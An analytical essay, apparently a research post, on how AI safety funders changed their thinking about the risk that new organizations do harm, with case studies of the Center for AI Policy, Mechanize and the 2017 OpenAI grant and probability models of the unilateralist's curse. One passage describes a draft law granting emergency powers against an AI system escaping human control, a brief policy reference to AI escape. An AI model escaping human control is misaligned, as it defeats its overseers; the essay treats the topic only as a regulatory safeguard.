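Coefficient Giving has many more staff working on technical AI safety than in 2023, when Cotra was expecting her first colleague that October. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* names four members of the technical team as mentors, including Jake Mendel, who had worked at Apollo Research. The team also takes MATS fellows as junior grantmakers, who may help plan new organizations. But spending has grown too, and each new founder needs more attention than an established grantee.

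Coefficient Giving has therefore simplified its grant decisions. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Investigations are shorter, and staff have removed steps that delayed the strongest applications. Tsimerman's $10 million took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

Quick decisions help founders, who might otherwise spend months unpaid, but they also mean that fewer people look for problems. Two people can judge a mathematician's institute in 12 days if they already know the field and the risk of harm is low. The same process would be less reassuring for a political campaign run by someone they had just met. Coefficient Giving has not said whether it checks riskier projects more thoroughly.

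### Reasons not to start something

Under the heading "Who shouldn't launch something new?", Coefficient Giving says that founding an organization takes a great deal of time over several years, and that people who cannot commit that time should consider a job in an existing group. It adds that some projects fit better inside an established organization, which may have the right expertise, relationships or equipment. It also advises founders to talk to anyone already working on the problem before they begin.

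It does not mention that a new organization could do harm. In 2021, Leung wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about this. Tailwind's applicants have to explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, but the public guidance does not ask how the work might increase it.

Some of the old advice remains, but its purpose has changed. Wiblin and Lempel told founders to ask why more experienced people had not filled a gap, partly because those people might have seen a danger. Tailwind's founders are advised to consult others to avoid duplicating their work and to gain supporters. These conversations could still reveal a danger, but a founder looking for supporters may not ask about one.

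Tailwind's staff also agree with another 2021 argument, that projects of this kind are hard to test. They tell applicants that nonprofits can't use rising revenue as a sign that something works, that a company's revenue may not match its effect on safety, and that experts disagree about basic assumptions. Leung and her colleagues took this as a reason for a slower process with more help from experts, but Tailwind's staff conclude that the stakes are high enough to try anyway.

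Coefficient Giving may still consider potential harm when it chooses among applicants. Its earlier call for governance proposals listed "project risks" among the criteria, although this could also cover the risk that a project fails. Leaving the warning out of a public advertisement may be sensible, since the warning could discourage careful founders and a funder can reject dangerous proposals without it. But this leaves the screening for harm entirely to the reviewers, who are short of time.

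### Staff, money and the view of risk

More staff made the public calls possible, since Cotra could not have read the applications in 2023. But a staff shortage cannot have been the only reason for the higher bar, which was still in place in February 2025, when Coefficient Giving had enough people to run an open call. By its own account, it was still short of staff when it launched Tailwind.

The money Coefficient Giving already had explains even less of the change, since Cotra said in 2023 that it wanted to spend more than it did. Expected donations matter more, because they change how a new organization affects the rest of the field. If donors are about to offer more money than existing groups can use, as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes, a new group competes with existing ones mostly for staff. Snodin had feared that new groups would compete for scarce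 grants.

Coefficient Giving has said that time is short and important work is not getting done, so turning founders away is a bigger loss than it used to be. It has not argued in public that new organizations are less likely to do harm than it once thought, and someone could accept its reasoning and still believe everything Wiblin and Lempel wrote about fragile fields. Success may also have made the staff more confident. Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI safety had "aged really well." Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is a good example, though the grant to OpenAI itself is harder to describe that way.

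Coefficient Giving may also be looking for different people. Cotra had been most worried about young and inexperienced founders, while the 2026 programs are aimed mainly at security experts, staff of leading AI companies and people who have already built something. Coefficient Giving could welcome all of them and still be as wary of a recent graduate with a plan. In April 2026, only five months before it launched Tailwind, it turned down Mehta because he lacked research experience, so its standards for founders without a strong record may not have changed much.

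## Closure and possible harm: the Center for AI Policy and Mechanize

In 2025, while taking open applications for policy work, Coefficient Giving turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that closed soon afterward. That April, three researchers left Epoch AI, a research institute that had received AI safety funding, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The people who urged caution in 2018 had already worried that a clumsy political group might make it harder for others to be heard, and that a project that began in the safety field might make AI more dangerous.

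### What the Center for AI Policy did

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. 80,000 Hours had warned against similar starts. CAIP hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the original team soon left. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases, joined to write legislation and ended up running the organization. By January 2025 he had a staff of ten, including three people with long experience of Congress.

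American charities can do only limited lobbying. CAIP therefore registered as a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely and endorse candidates, but whose donors get no tax deduction. It lobbied for a complete draft law on AI safety that its staff had written.

Under the proposed law, companies building the most advanced models would have to pay for private safety audits. A small new government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found them inadequate. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and identify their customers. The government would also get emergency powers to act against an AI system that was escaping human control. CAIP published the first version in April 2024. The second version, published a year later, relied more on private auditors in order to appeal to Republicans. CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development,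 because congressional staff tended to end the meeting when anyone suggested one.

By May 2025, Green-Lowe had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the news. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He would not name the offices, saying that doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen of others' bills. It was the only listed supporter of one, a bill to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

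Green-Lowe did not think the lack of new laws showed that CAIP had failed. He expected Congress to act only after a large public movement or a disaster, as it had after the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. CAIP's job was to have a plan and good relationships ready for that moment. The strategy is reasonable, but it gives donors almost nothing to judge in the meantime, and it produces little if the group closes before then.

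The whole effort cost roughly $2 million. A tax filing that the nonprofit database Impala lists under 2024 shows $673,200 in revenue and $301,500 in expenses. The filing probably covers CAIP's first year, because the surplus equals the group's net assets. CAIP reported spending $483,720 on lobbying between December 2023 and early 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. If the meetings were all that CAIP achieved, each one cost about $4,900.

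### Why it ran out of money

In 2024, several donors wrote CAIP six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to find a new employee but only one hour to raise that person's salary for a year, and he based his hiring on that estimate. The next year funding fell by more than half, and in May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other possible funders had declined to help.

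Kraus soon wrote in CAIP's newsletter (*AI Policy Weekly #77*) that CAIP was closing for lack of money. By June the group could no longer pay anyone.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' priorities. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that funders' own AI safety teams had four people with academic backgrounds for every one with political experience. He thought these teams favored research because it was familiar, and that nothing in their procedures corrected for this. In an earlier job, he had helped counties choose which homelessness programs to fund. Applicants could see in advance that, for example, enrolling clients in health insurance was worth up to three points. No AI safety funder had told him how many meetings or amended bills it expected for $2 million. He wrote that he might have turned the work down if he had known the standard in 2023.

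Coefficient Giving's rejection letter gave reasons but no scores. Its staff praised CAIP's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than they had first thought. But they had doubts about its "political aptitudes", and said CAIP did not clear their "especially high bar" for groups of its legal type, for which money was scarce. They added that several other organizations were doing great work in AI safety advocacy. Longview also said CAIP was doing good work, but that its donors could not fund all the better opportunities it had found.

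Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score projects from -5 to +5, with negative scores for projects they expect to do harm. One manager told Green-Lowe he was worried that CAIP was blurring the risk of extinction with more ordinary problems, such as unreliable software, to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, but got no direct answer.

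Another grantmaker there had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevented, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If CAIP's work had lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would have prevented 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. If the work had instead made AI safety a partisan issue and raised the risk by the same amount, CAIP would have scored minus 100. The grantmaker later concluded that nobody could make such estimates reliably. For a lobbying group, it may be hard to tell even whether the work lowers or raises the risk.

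After CAIP closed, a former employee wrote a more critical account of it. The employee wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, that the staff had disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and that two founding members had left early. One of them, co-founder Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and did not think CAIP was strong enough to succeed in time. People familiar with the funders told the employee that such problems explained the rejections better than any dislike of advocacy.

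A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal also advised small donors to be careful, arguing that when every large funder has declined to support a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and funders have little to gain from publishing it. The advice is sensible for a donor, but it leaves the group no way to answer the criticism. It also assumes the funders reached their opinions separately, but one adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP earlier, admitted to mainly deferring to what people in Washington said.

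Other commenters suspected that funders with money in AI companies did not want to fund advocacy for laws that would slow those companies down. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, because he invested early in Anthropic and his fund still supported CAIP.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Coefficient Giving openly held advocacy groups to a higher standard, but some of them met it. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, agreed that a lack of political will was the biggest obstacle to reducing the risk, but thought most concrete progress came from people working behind the scenes for years. That view may also have counted against a group like CAIP. The former employee's best guess was that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Funders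 had become more open to founders of research groups well before they became more open to founders of lobbying groups.

### Whether CAIP left damage behind

The employee thought funders preferred research partly because a bad research project usually just wastes effort, while bad advocacy could lock in a flawed law, make the subject partisan, use up congressional attention, or damage the whole field's reputation.

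Congress passed none of CAIP's proposals, so CAIP did not lock in a flawed law. It worked with both parties to try to avoid partisanship, and nobody has traced any partisan fight over AI to it. It also does not seem to have kept other groups out, since Coefficient Giving said the field of advocacy groups had improved while CAIP was operating. In February 2025, Congressman Bill Foster spent half an hour at an event where 14 student teams demonstrated dangers from AI. He has since attended other events on the subject.

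Damage to the field's reputation is much harder to rule out. A congressional aide who found CAIP naive could decline the next group's invitation without telling anyone why. The former employee discussed the closure with many people and heard nobody argue that CAIP had done more harm than good, but its harshest critics may not have wanted to say so to someone who had worked there.

Green-Lowe warned that the closure would damage relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates. He was asking for money when he wrote this, but his concern was reasonable, since an aide who has spent two years getting to know a group may be slower to trust its successor. Some of the work has survived. The former employee compiled a package of internal documents for anyone who wants to try again, and the newsletter's writer planned to continue something similar independently.

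CAIP spent about $2 million and used a little under 12 years of staff time, and no one has shown that it did lasting damage. This fits Hobbhahn's claim that failed organizations do little harm better than it fits the warnings of 2018, even though those warnings were most severe about CAIP's area of work. But CAIP is only one case, and it may have been harmless mainly because Congress was passing very few laws of any kind.

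### Mechanize and its critics

Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022, left with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize. In their announcement, they said they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible.

Mechanize's founders planned to build RL environments that simulate real workplaces. Models at the time were unreliable and struggled to carry out long plans, and the founders thought practice would help. The company would also produce benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do.

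*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the public reaction, much of which was about jobs. People in AI safety instead objected that donors had supported Epoch to understand AI's progress and prepare for its dangers, and three people who had built their expertise there were now going to speed that progress up. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for using its benchmarks. Epoch had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck.

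One commenter asked whether Epoch owed its donors any money. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, so it could have been spending donations from people worried about AI after its leaders had become less worried. The commenter compared this to a progressive group that becomes moderate and keeps spending progressives' donations. But Epoch's change was less dramatic, and donors could still use the data and forecasts they had paid for.

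Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed. He said he had started Epoch to learn more about AI risk and had since become more skeptical of it. He personally favored faster development, partly so that his older relatives would live to benefit. He would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI turning out badly for the world from 15% to 1%. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's research. Two well-known forecasts of rapid and dangerous progress, one by Kokotajlo and his colleagues and the other by Leopold Aschenbrenner, relied heavily on that research.

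Epoch kept its largest AI safety funder after the dispute. Coefficient Giving later renewed its support with $68 million, which suggests that it still valued Epoch's research and did not hold Epoch responsible for what its former staff did.

### The founders' defense

Mechanize's founders did not accept that they were doing harm. They argued that automating work would produce explosive economic growth and much higher living standards. They had also said in podcasts that they found the usual arguments for catastrophic risk unconvincing. If they are right about that, the harm would come from delay, because people would stay poor or die of diseases that a richer world could cure.

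An investor in Mechanize added that AI that does ordinary jobs worried him less than the "geniuses in a data center" that the leading AI companies were trying to build. A critic replied that training environments help develop both kinds of AI. A model that learns to work through a long programming project may also be better at AI research.

Defenders of the founders pointed out that they had never hidden their views. Barnett in particular had argued against the field's consensus for years. Their openness answers the charge of dishonesty, but it does not make the company safer. It also meant that Epoch's funders and leaders could have anticipated the disagreement.

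The unilateralist's curse partly describes the case. Many people in and around AI safety had the skills to build training environments, and most of those who worried about catastrophe thought building them was a bad idea. The three who thought it was a good idea went ahead. But the curse concerns people who share a goal, and here the two sides also disagreed about how much weight to give people alive today, so more discussion might not have changed anyone's mind.

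Another commenter thought the critics were exaggerating, because very ambitious AI startups usually fail. This argument looked less convincing in August 2026, when Google was seeking Mechanize's technology and staff in a proposed $1.5 billion deal (SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026)). The sum is nine times the grant that created Resolution. It does not measure harm, but Google, a leading AI developer, evidently expected Mechanize to help it considerably.

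Other companies might have done the same work if Mechanize had not existed. In July 2026 the hiring and data company Mercor bought Deeptune, another maker of training environments (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The same month, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million from investors including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated offices (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

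Mechanize has so many competitors that it probably brought some progress forward by a few months at most. That could still matter a great deal if timelines are short, as people who count Apollo's or Timaeus's head start as a benefit assume.

It is even less clear how much of this to blame on Epoch's donors. Mechanize's founders were capable and could have learned the business elsewhere, though Epoch gave them a reputation and several years to study what AI models could not yet do. Stricter treatment of new founders would not have stopped them, because Epoch was already an established research group when they left, and their investor-backed company did not need a safety funder's approval.

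### The older example of OpenAI

Coefficient Giving had made a much more famous bet of this kind in 2017, when it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. At $10 million a year, the grant was larger than Farquhar's estimate for the whole AI safety field in 2016.

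The funder mainly hoped that a close relationship would make OpenAI more careful. OpenAI later created a for-profit company, took billions of dollars from Microsoft and, with ChatGPT, set off a race to build more powerful models. Anyone who considers that race dangerous has reason to regret the grant.

OpenAI had other rich backers and would almost certainly have existed without this grant. The board seat may also have done some good that outsiders cannot see. The more plausible harm is that the grant made OpenAI look like a responsible place for people worried about AI to work, which helped it recruit them. Nobody has measured this effect, and some of those recruits did valuable safety research or left to start other organizations.

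OpenAI and Epoch both had talented staff and a credible plan, unlike the inexperienced founders who made Cotra cautious. Any harm came after they succeeded, when the organization or people it employed moved toward work that the original donors would not have chosen to fund. Checking the founders' competence would not have revealed this danger, and their competence made the possible harm larger.

### Two companies against 150 organizations

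In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd compared two companies he counted as harmful, Mechanize and Calaveras, with about 150 safety organizations, and calculated that harmful companies made up 1.3% of the total. He acknowledged that there were probably other examples.

Habryka, who had argued with Kidd about the quality of MATS participants, thought instead that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize. Adding the first three companies to Kidd's two would raise the share only to about 3%, but those three have had far more influence on AI than the other 150 organizations combined.

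Habryka predicted that many more such companies would come out of AI safety by November 2027. A year after he made the prediction, the business is attracting money. But Bespoke Labs, Deeptune and Plato count toward it only if their founders came from AI safety, and nobody seems to have published a list of companies whose founders did.

Field-wide figures on foundings and closures since 2023 are missing too. Kidd did not say when the 150 organizations had started or whether he was counting any that had closed. Smaller groups are easier to follow. Of the three organizations that Catalyze Impact presented as its most promising, Luthien and Coordinal had both closed by the end of summer 2026. Their closures are some evidence of how often young organizations fail, but neither did any obvious harm to anyone except the founders.

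Whether starting more organizations is a good idea depends on how much good or harm each one does, which even a complete count would not show. Suppose that each of Kidd's 150 does one unit of good. The two companies would then have to do 75 units of harm each to cancel it out. If only 15 of the 150 do any good, 7.5 units each would be enough.

A record with no disasters would not be much more reassuring. If 2% of new organizations caused a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 150. If each disaster also undid the good of 100 ordinary organizations, then for every 100 that started, 98 would do 98 units of good in total and two would together do 200 units of harm. A funder could see 150 organizations do well and still be making things worse on average. Large successes can change the total just as much, so leaving out the chance of another Apollo would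 bias the calculation against new organizations.

People who study the record also disagree about whether the largest organizations have done more good or harm. Kidd thinks Anthropic's safety research has real value, while Habryka thinks safety researchers at the leading companies have largely set the field back. Mechanize's founders would count their own company as a success. Counting the small organizations more carefully will do little to resolve the argument until people agree about whether Anthropic has made the world safer.

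## How the reasoning about downside risk changed

Nobody can yet measure the total good and harm that AI safety organizations have done, so funders rely on arguments about how much damage a new one is likely to do. Marius Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd argued that most new groups are too small to do much damage. Others argued that waiting had become more harmful, or that a funder could close a project that proved harmful after it started. Each argument addresses part of the worry people had in 2018.

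### What a group with less than $50 million can do

Hobbhahn accepted in 2023 that a safety organization might "pull a switcheroo" and speed up AI development. But he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that training models had become too expensive for most groups. He thought an organization with less than about $50 million probably could not train anything close to the most advanced models. Apollo Research, one of the better-funded new groups, started with about $2 million.

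This is a good reason not to fear that a five-person nonprofit will quietly become another OpenAI, but it only describes a group when it gets its first grant. Coefficient Giving's 2017 grant to OpenAI was only $30 million, and Goodfire has raised $200 million from investors since its founding. The threshold has presumably risen with the cost of training, but a donor would have to check again whether the group had crossed it each time the group raised money, and by then might have no say.

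An advocacy group can do harm without computing power. The Center for AI Policy spent about $2 million in total, and a group of that size could still turn one political party against AI regulation. Hobbhahn was writing mainly about research groups and did not mean his argument to cover harm from advocacy.

At least one funder still treats advocacy as a special case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets selected people make quick "speculation grants" on their own judgment. In a conversation that Chen published in 2026, Oliver Habryka said the fund had suddenly stopped these grants to advocacy groups, which held up money for about 25 organizations. He guessed the total was between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka, who had built much of the fund's process, thought the fund had become too risk-averse. He did not give the fund's reason, but concern about the unilateralist's curse would also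 be a reason to stop single grantmakers from funding advocacy alone.

Ideas can leak out of a small research group too, and they are easy to copy. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways safety research can make AI more capable. Research that gets an AI system to do what its owners want also makes the system more useful to them. Some safety methods also work only if the AI first becomes better at something, such as predicting how people think.

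Hobbhahn admitted that his own kind of work carried this risk, since building AI agents to test them, or finding out how models work, could help people who want more capable models. He suggested that groups weigh the benefits and risks of each result, consult outsiders they trust, and choose carefully what to share and with whom. Apollo's experience of withholding research had been mixed.

Staff can also leave and take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI, whose former researchers founded Mechanize, had received less than $34 million from Coefficient Giving over four years. Judged by that funding, Epoch was well below Hobbhahn's threshold.

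### Small ventures in a very large industry

Kidd's argument was about the size of the industry. In 2025, a commenter named Cleo told him that AI safety founders should be averse to risk because a failed safety group can do unlimited harm, whereas a failed startup costs its investors only their money. Jade Leung's team had made a similar argument in 2021.

Kidd replied that a typical AI safety startup would struggle to do significant harm, let alone enough to outweigh its expected benefits, because so much of the economy was already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier company the size of Mistral, the French developer, and for a "toxic" advocacy group. He wasn't sure about Mechanize and Calaveras.

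Kidd points out that a small group could make AI noticeably safer even if it can't noticeably speed AI up. Far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable, so one more team makes a bigger difference to safety.

Kidd's reasoning is weak because he considered one venture at a time while asking for many. If a company that sells training tools speeds up AI development by 0.1% over five years, it brings progress forward by less than two days. A hundred such companies would bring it forward by about six months. Kidd knew of only two companies of this kind, so the total effect may well be tiny, but it depends on how many founders the new programs encourage and how many of them find that training tools are the most profitable thing to sell.

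His argument also applies only to the risk of speeding up AI. A congressional aide who has had a bad meeting with one safety group may still refuse to meet with the next, however much Google spends on data centers.

Cleo and Kidd may have meant different things by risk. A founder can risk her own salary and career and still be very careful about what she publishes and whom she lobbies. Kidd conceded that founders perhaps should be risk-averse, but he wanted the field to do more for the few competent founders who cared about AI safety.

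### Habryka on applicants and incubators

Habryka told Kidd that many more people should found organizations, but he thought Kidd's arguments for this were weak. He worried that more money and more programs would attract people who were good at getting selected, and that nothing would correct the mistake afterward.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he did not really understand the worry about diluting the field. He argued that if unsuitable people applied, grantmakers and training programs could keep their standards high, and funders could slow the field's growth as a last resort. Habryka answered that some of the people who are turned away stay around, believe they deserve the field's money, and learn to look like the applicants who get it. He compared this to a market for "lemons," or bad used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers stop trusting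 any of them and honest sellers can't get a fair price.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 sincere people and 10 pretenders apply to a program, which accepts half of the sincere people and a tenth of the pretenders. It admits 50 sincere people and one pretender. A few years later, more money is available, so 200 pretenders apply, and they have learned enough to get in 30% of the time. The program now admits 60 pretenders along with its 50 sincere people.

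Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. He also pointed to falling acceptance rates, including a drop for mentors from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for the winter 2026 program. Habryka replied that his theory predicts falling rates, and he was right that they do not settle whether the bar rose. In the example, the acceptance rate drops from 46% to 37% while the accepted group gets much worse.

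Better evidence would come from following participants for several years to see what they work on once nobody is selecting them. Habryka offered a bet along these lines about the newer organizations Kidd was excited about, to be judged after five years by a small panel of trusted people.

Since the market would not correct AI safety founders, Habryka wanted them to show that they understood the problem by publishing their ideas, or at least to spend substantial time learning from someone who had. Kidd agreed that founders should test their plans on other people, but he did not think this required original research or forum posts, except perhaps from those leading research groups. Habryka's requirement would catch founders who had never thought about the problem, but it would also favor people who enjoy arguing in public, and applicants can learn to imitate good writing.

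He was even more doubtful about people who wanted to help others found organizations. He told Chen in 2026 that he had been on a "crusade against incubators" for years and had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start one. Most wanted to incubate organizations in a field where they had never done valuable work. He was tentatively excited about Chen's incubator, Surplus, and said this was a very high bar.

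Leung's team had been skeptical of the same kind of incubator. In a discussion with An1lam, another commenter explained the difference by comparing AI safety with Dropbox. When Dropbox started, nobody was an expert in storing files on the internet, so its founders could become the experts by building it, and their failure would hardly have affected anyone else. The commenter argued that founders in AI and biology can't become experts just by trying, and that their failures may hurt other people.

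### The unilateralist's curse in numbers

A field with more founders and funders is also more exposed to the unilateralist's curse. The invented figures below illustrate how much the number of funders can matter.

Suppose 20 people could each start a project that would do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all 20 judge it correctly is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. So there is a 64% chance that somebody tries.

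If the project needs money from the only funder in the field, and that funder approves 10% of harmful projects, the chance that it goes ahead falls to about 6%. With eight funders who judge independently and have the same error rate, there is a 57% chance that at least one approves, and the project goes ahead about 37% of the time.

The same eight funders also make good projects more likely to get funded. Suppose each funder independently rejects half of the good proposals it receives. With a single funder, half of the good projects get no money, but a founder who applies to all eight has a 99.6% chance of being funded by at least one.

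Whether eight funders are better than one depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Going from one funder to eight adds about 50 percentage points to a good project's chance of being funded and 30 points to a harmful one's. Suppose somebody always proposes the good ideas, and there is one harmful idea for every good one. Eight funders are then better on balance only if a harmful project does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a good project does good. With ten good ideas for every harmful one, the limit is about 16 times.

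If Kidd is right about small ventures, most harmful projects would fall well under that limit. But if Kokotajlo and Oprea are right about rare disasters, the average harm could be much greater. If a few disasters meant that the average harmful project did 100 times as much harm as a good project does good, wider funding would make things worse even with ten good projects for each harmful one.

Funders can get much better results if they tell each other what they think. The table uses the same error rates throughout and changes only how many funders have to approve.

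| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good proposal gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 6% | 50% |
| Any one of eight | 37% | 99.6% |
| Any two of eight | 12% | 96% |
| Any three of eight | 2% | 86% |
| Any four of eight | 0.3% | 64% |

A field that required approval from three of eight funders would fund fewer harmful projects and many more good ones than a field with one funder. But it would be slower, and founders already complain about waiting. Coefficient Giving's typical grant now needs approval from two people, but they work together and one has investigated the grant, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

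It also helps if founders consult others. Suppose each of the 20 people asks two different outsiders, who are also wrong 5% of the time, and goes ahead only if at least one of them agrees. The chance that somebody starts the harmful project falls from 64% to about 9%. If eight funders each decide alone, the project would then get funded about 5% of the time, slightly less often than with one funder and founders who consult nobody.

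Requiring a majority vote of all 20 people would be too strict. It would almost never approve the harmful project, but it would also block good ideas that few people appreciate. If each person has only a 30% chance of recognizing a good idea, somebody will still start it 96% of the time when founders ask two outsiders, compared with about 2% of the time under a majority vote.

All of this assumes that people make mistakes independently, which they often don't. In 2023, according to a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, other funders in the movement often took their cues from Coefficient Giving. If eight funders all copy one of them, neither harmful nor good projects are more likely to get money than they would be with a single funder. If everyone in the field shares a mistaken belief, founders can consult widely without discovering it.

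As Habryka described the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process to Chen, each adviser ranks the applicants separately, and the donor then sees which grants would result from giving each adviser more or less money. One enthusiastic adviser can get a project funded, but a donor who finds that adviser's reasoning poor can cut their share. The process also includes an artificial adviser that averages everyone's preferences, so a donor who sent all the money through it would let the doubters offset the enthusiasts.

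### Closing a project after it starts

In a 2021 reply to An1lam, someone who had previously warned about accidental harm suggested that funders who can't reliably recognize harmful projects in advance could instead close them quickly. The writer may have been Jonas Vollmer, who had given such a warning in London and took part in the same discussion.

The writer cared more about being able to shut down projects that turned out to be harmful than about preventing the damage, unless a project would do very large harm from the start. Offering money and advice could improve funders' chances of closing a bad project, because founders who worked closely with them would be more likely to listen. If this is right, an incubator can make the field safer by advising people who would have started something anyway.

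For this to work, somebody has to notice the harm in time and have the power to stop it. A funder that pays for most of a nonprofit's work can usually close it by not renewing the grant, as happened to the Center for AI Policy when its donors left. But Mechanize did not need money from safety funders, and Coefficient Giving's one seat on OpenAI's board did not give it the power to close the company.

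Having more funders also makes a bad project harder to shut down. Suppose each funder independently recognizes the harm and refuses to pay 70% of the time. A project with only one possible funder would be refused 70% of the time, while a project with eight would be refused by all of them only about 6% of the time.

Longer grants spare good founders from constant fundraising, but they also give harmful projects more time to operate. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's evaluators offered money for three to six months, so they could have withdrawn support quickly, whereas Project Tailwind's seed grants last 18 to 36 months.

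A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* wanted new teams to belong to established organizations, which would have full authority over them and limit their access to sensitive research. The commenter feared that more independent groups would mean more leaks of dangerous information, more accidental work on capabilities, more conflict between organizations and more mental health crises. Someone else agreed that not everyone should run an organization and hoped that AI safety would eventually have standards like those in engineering and financial reporting, but thought that for now independent researchers should pursue varied projects to find out what those standards ought to be.

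An established organization can stop one of its own teams much faster than a donor can close a nonprofit, but it can't keep the team's members from quitting, as the founders of Mechanize did. It may also stop good work that its leaders dislike, and the researchers doing that work could not simply ask another funder.

### The cost of waiting

A funder as worried about harm as people were in 2018 might still fund more founders if the downsides of waiting had grown. Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that even someone who planned to spend more than half the budget in the final year before very advanced AI would need trained people to spend it on. He was responding to people who thought current research was almost irrelevant and wanted to save their money for "the end game," the last stretch before such AI.

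By 2026 the main argument for funding founders quickly was that most of the institutions needed for advanced AI did not exist, and that there might be much less time to build them than people had thought. Muehlhauser made this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*.

One example is the technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement to pause AI training. A group that starts work on it two years late might have nothing ready when negotiators need it, because special hardware takes a long time to design, test and manufacture, and both sides would have to try to break it before they could trust it. Tom Milton, who runs the British hardware lab Amodo Design, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers in the world were working on this. If the United States and China agreed to a pause next month, he said, the only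 option would be to shut down data centers entirely, whereas better tools would let them keep running existing models.

This makes good projects more valuable, but it doesn't make harmful ones rarer, and it may make their damage harder to repair. If an advocacy group discredits a proposal ten years before it is needed, other people have time to win back support, but six months would probably be too short.

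People who think time is short can therefore become more worried about some kinds of harm. In 2026, Robert Wiblin, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, urged staff at AI companies to reconsider their jobs, partly because helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before, especially if it allowed AI systems to improve themselves sooner.

Short timelines also leave less time to prepare. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that everyone should plan for at least the next five or ten years. He said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. If the person gets nothing else done during that year, catching up takes five more years, or six in total. With a 50% improvement, it takes three years in total.

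By this calculation, the older advice to spend one to three years in a field before leading a high-stakes project looks harder to justify. Someone with only five years to have an effect who spent three of them preparing would have to become two and a half times as productive to break even. But the calculation leaves out the damage an unprepared founder might do, which was the main reason for the advice.

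### What 80,000 Hours now tells founders

80,000 Hours was already recommending founding to some people in 2023. That September, the same month as Hobbhahn's post, Todd (2023) wrote in the career review *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* that starting an organization to tackle a pressing global problem could be extremely high impact. A founder would find a gap, work out and investigate a solution, and ideally build something that could continue without them.

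Kidd complained in 2025 that the review felt like a stub, and that the founders on the 80,000 Hours podcast almost always led research as well. He wanted 80,000 Hours to treat founding an AI safety organization as a leading career option.

80,000 Hours has since moved a long way toward what he asked for. By August 2026, it had career reviews on founding new organizations, expanding organizations that help AI go well, and AI safety advocacy. It later interviewed Muehlhauser and his colleague Max Nadeau about the founders Coefficient Giving was looking for. According to the introduction to Nadeau's interview, millions of dollars are available to anyone who can launch a successful nonprofit AI safety startup, and the hard part is finding people to take the money.

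That introduction does require founders to give a convincing account of how their work will reduce catastrophic risks, including who will use the research or change a decision because of it. This requirement should discourage people from starting groups that would produce papers nobody reads. It protects less well against harm, because a founder with a persuasive but mistaken plan can meet it. Neither introduction mentions that a new organization could make things worse.

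80,000 Hours still warns about harm in other careers. Its advice on national security work lists a real risk of doing harm, for example by making dangerous uses of AI seem legitimate. Its summary of grantmaking says that grantmakers can incubate projects and recruit founders. The drawbacks it lists include stress, low visibility and difficulty getting hired, but not the risk of funding something harmful.

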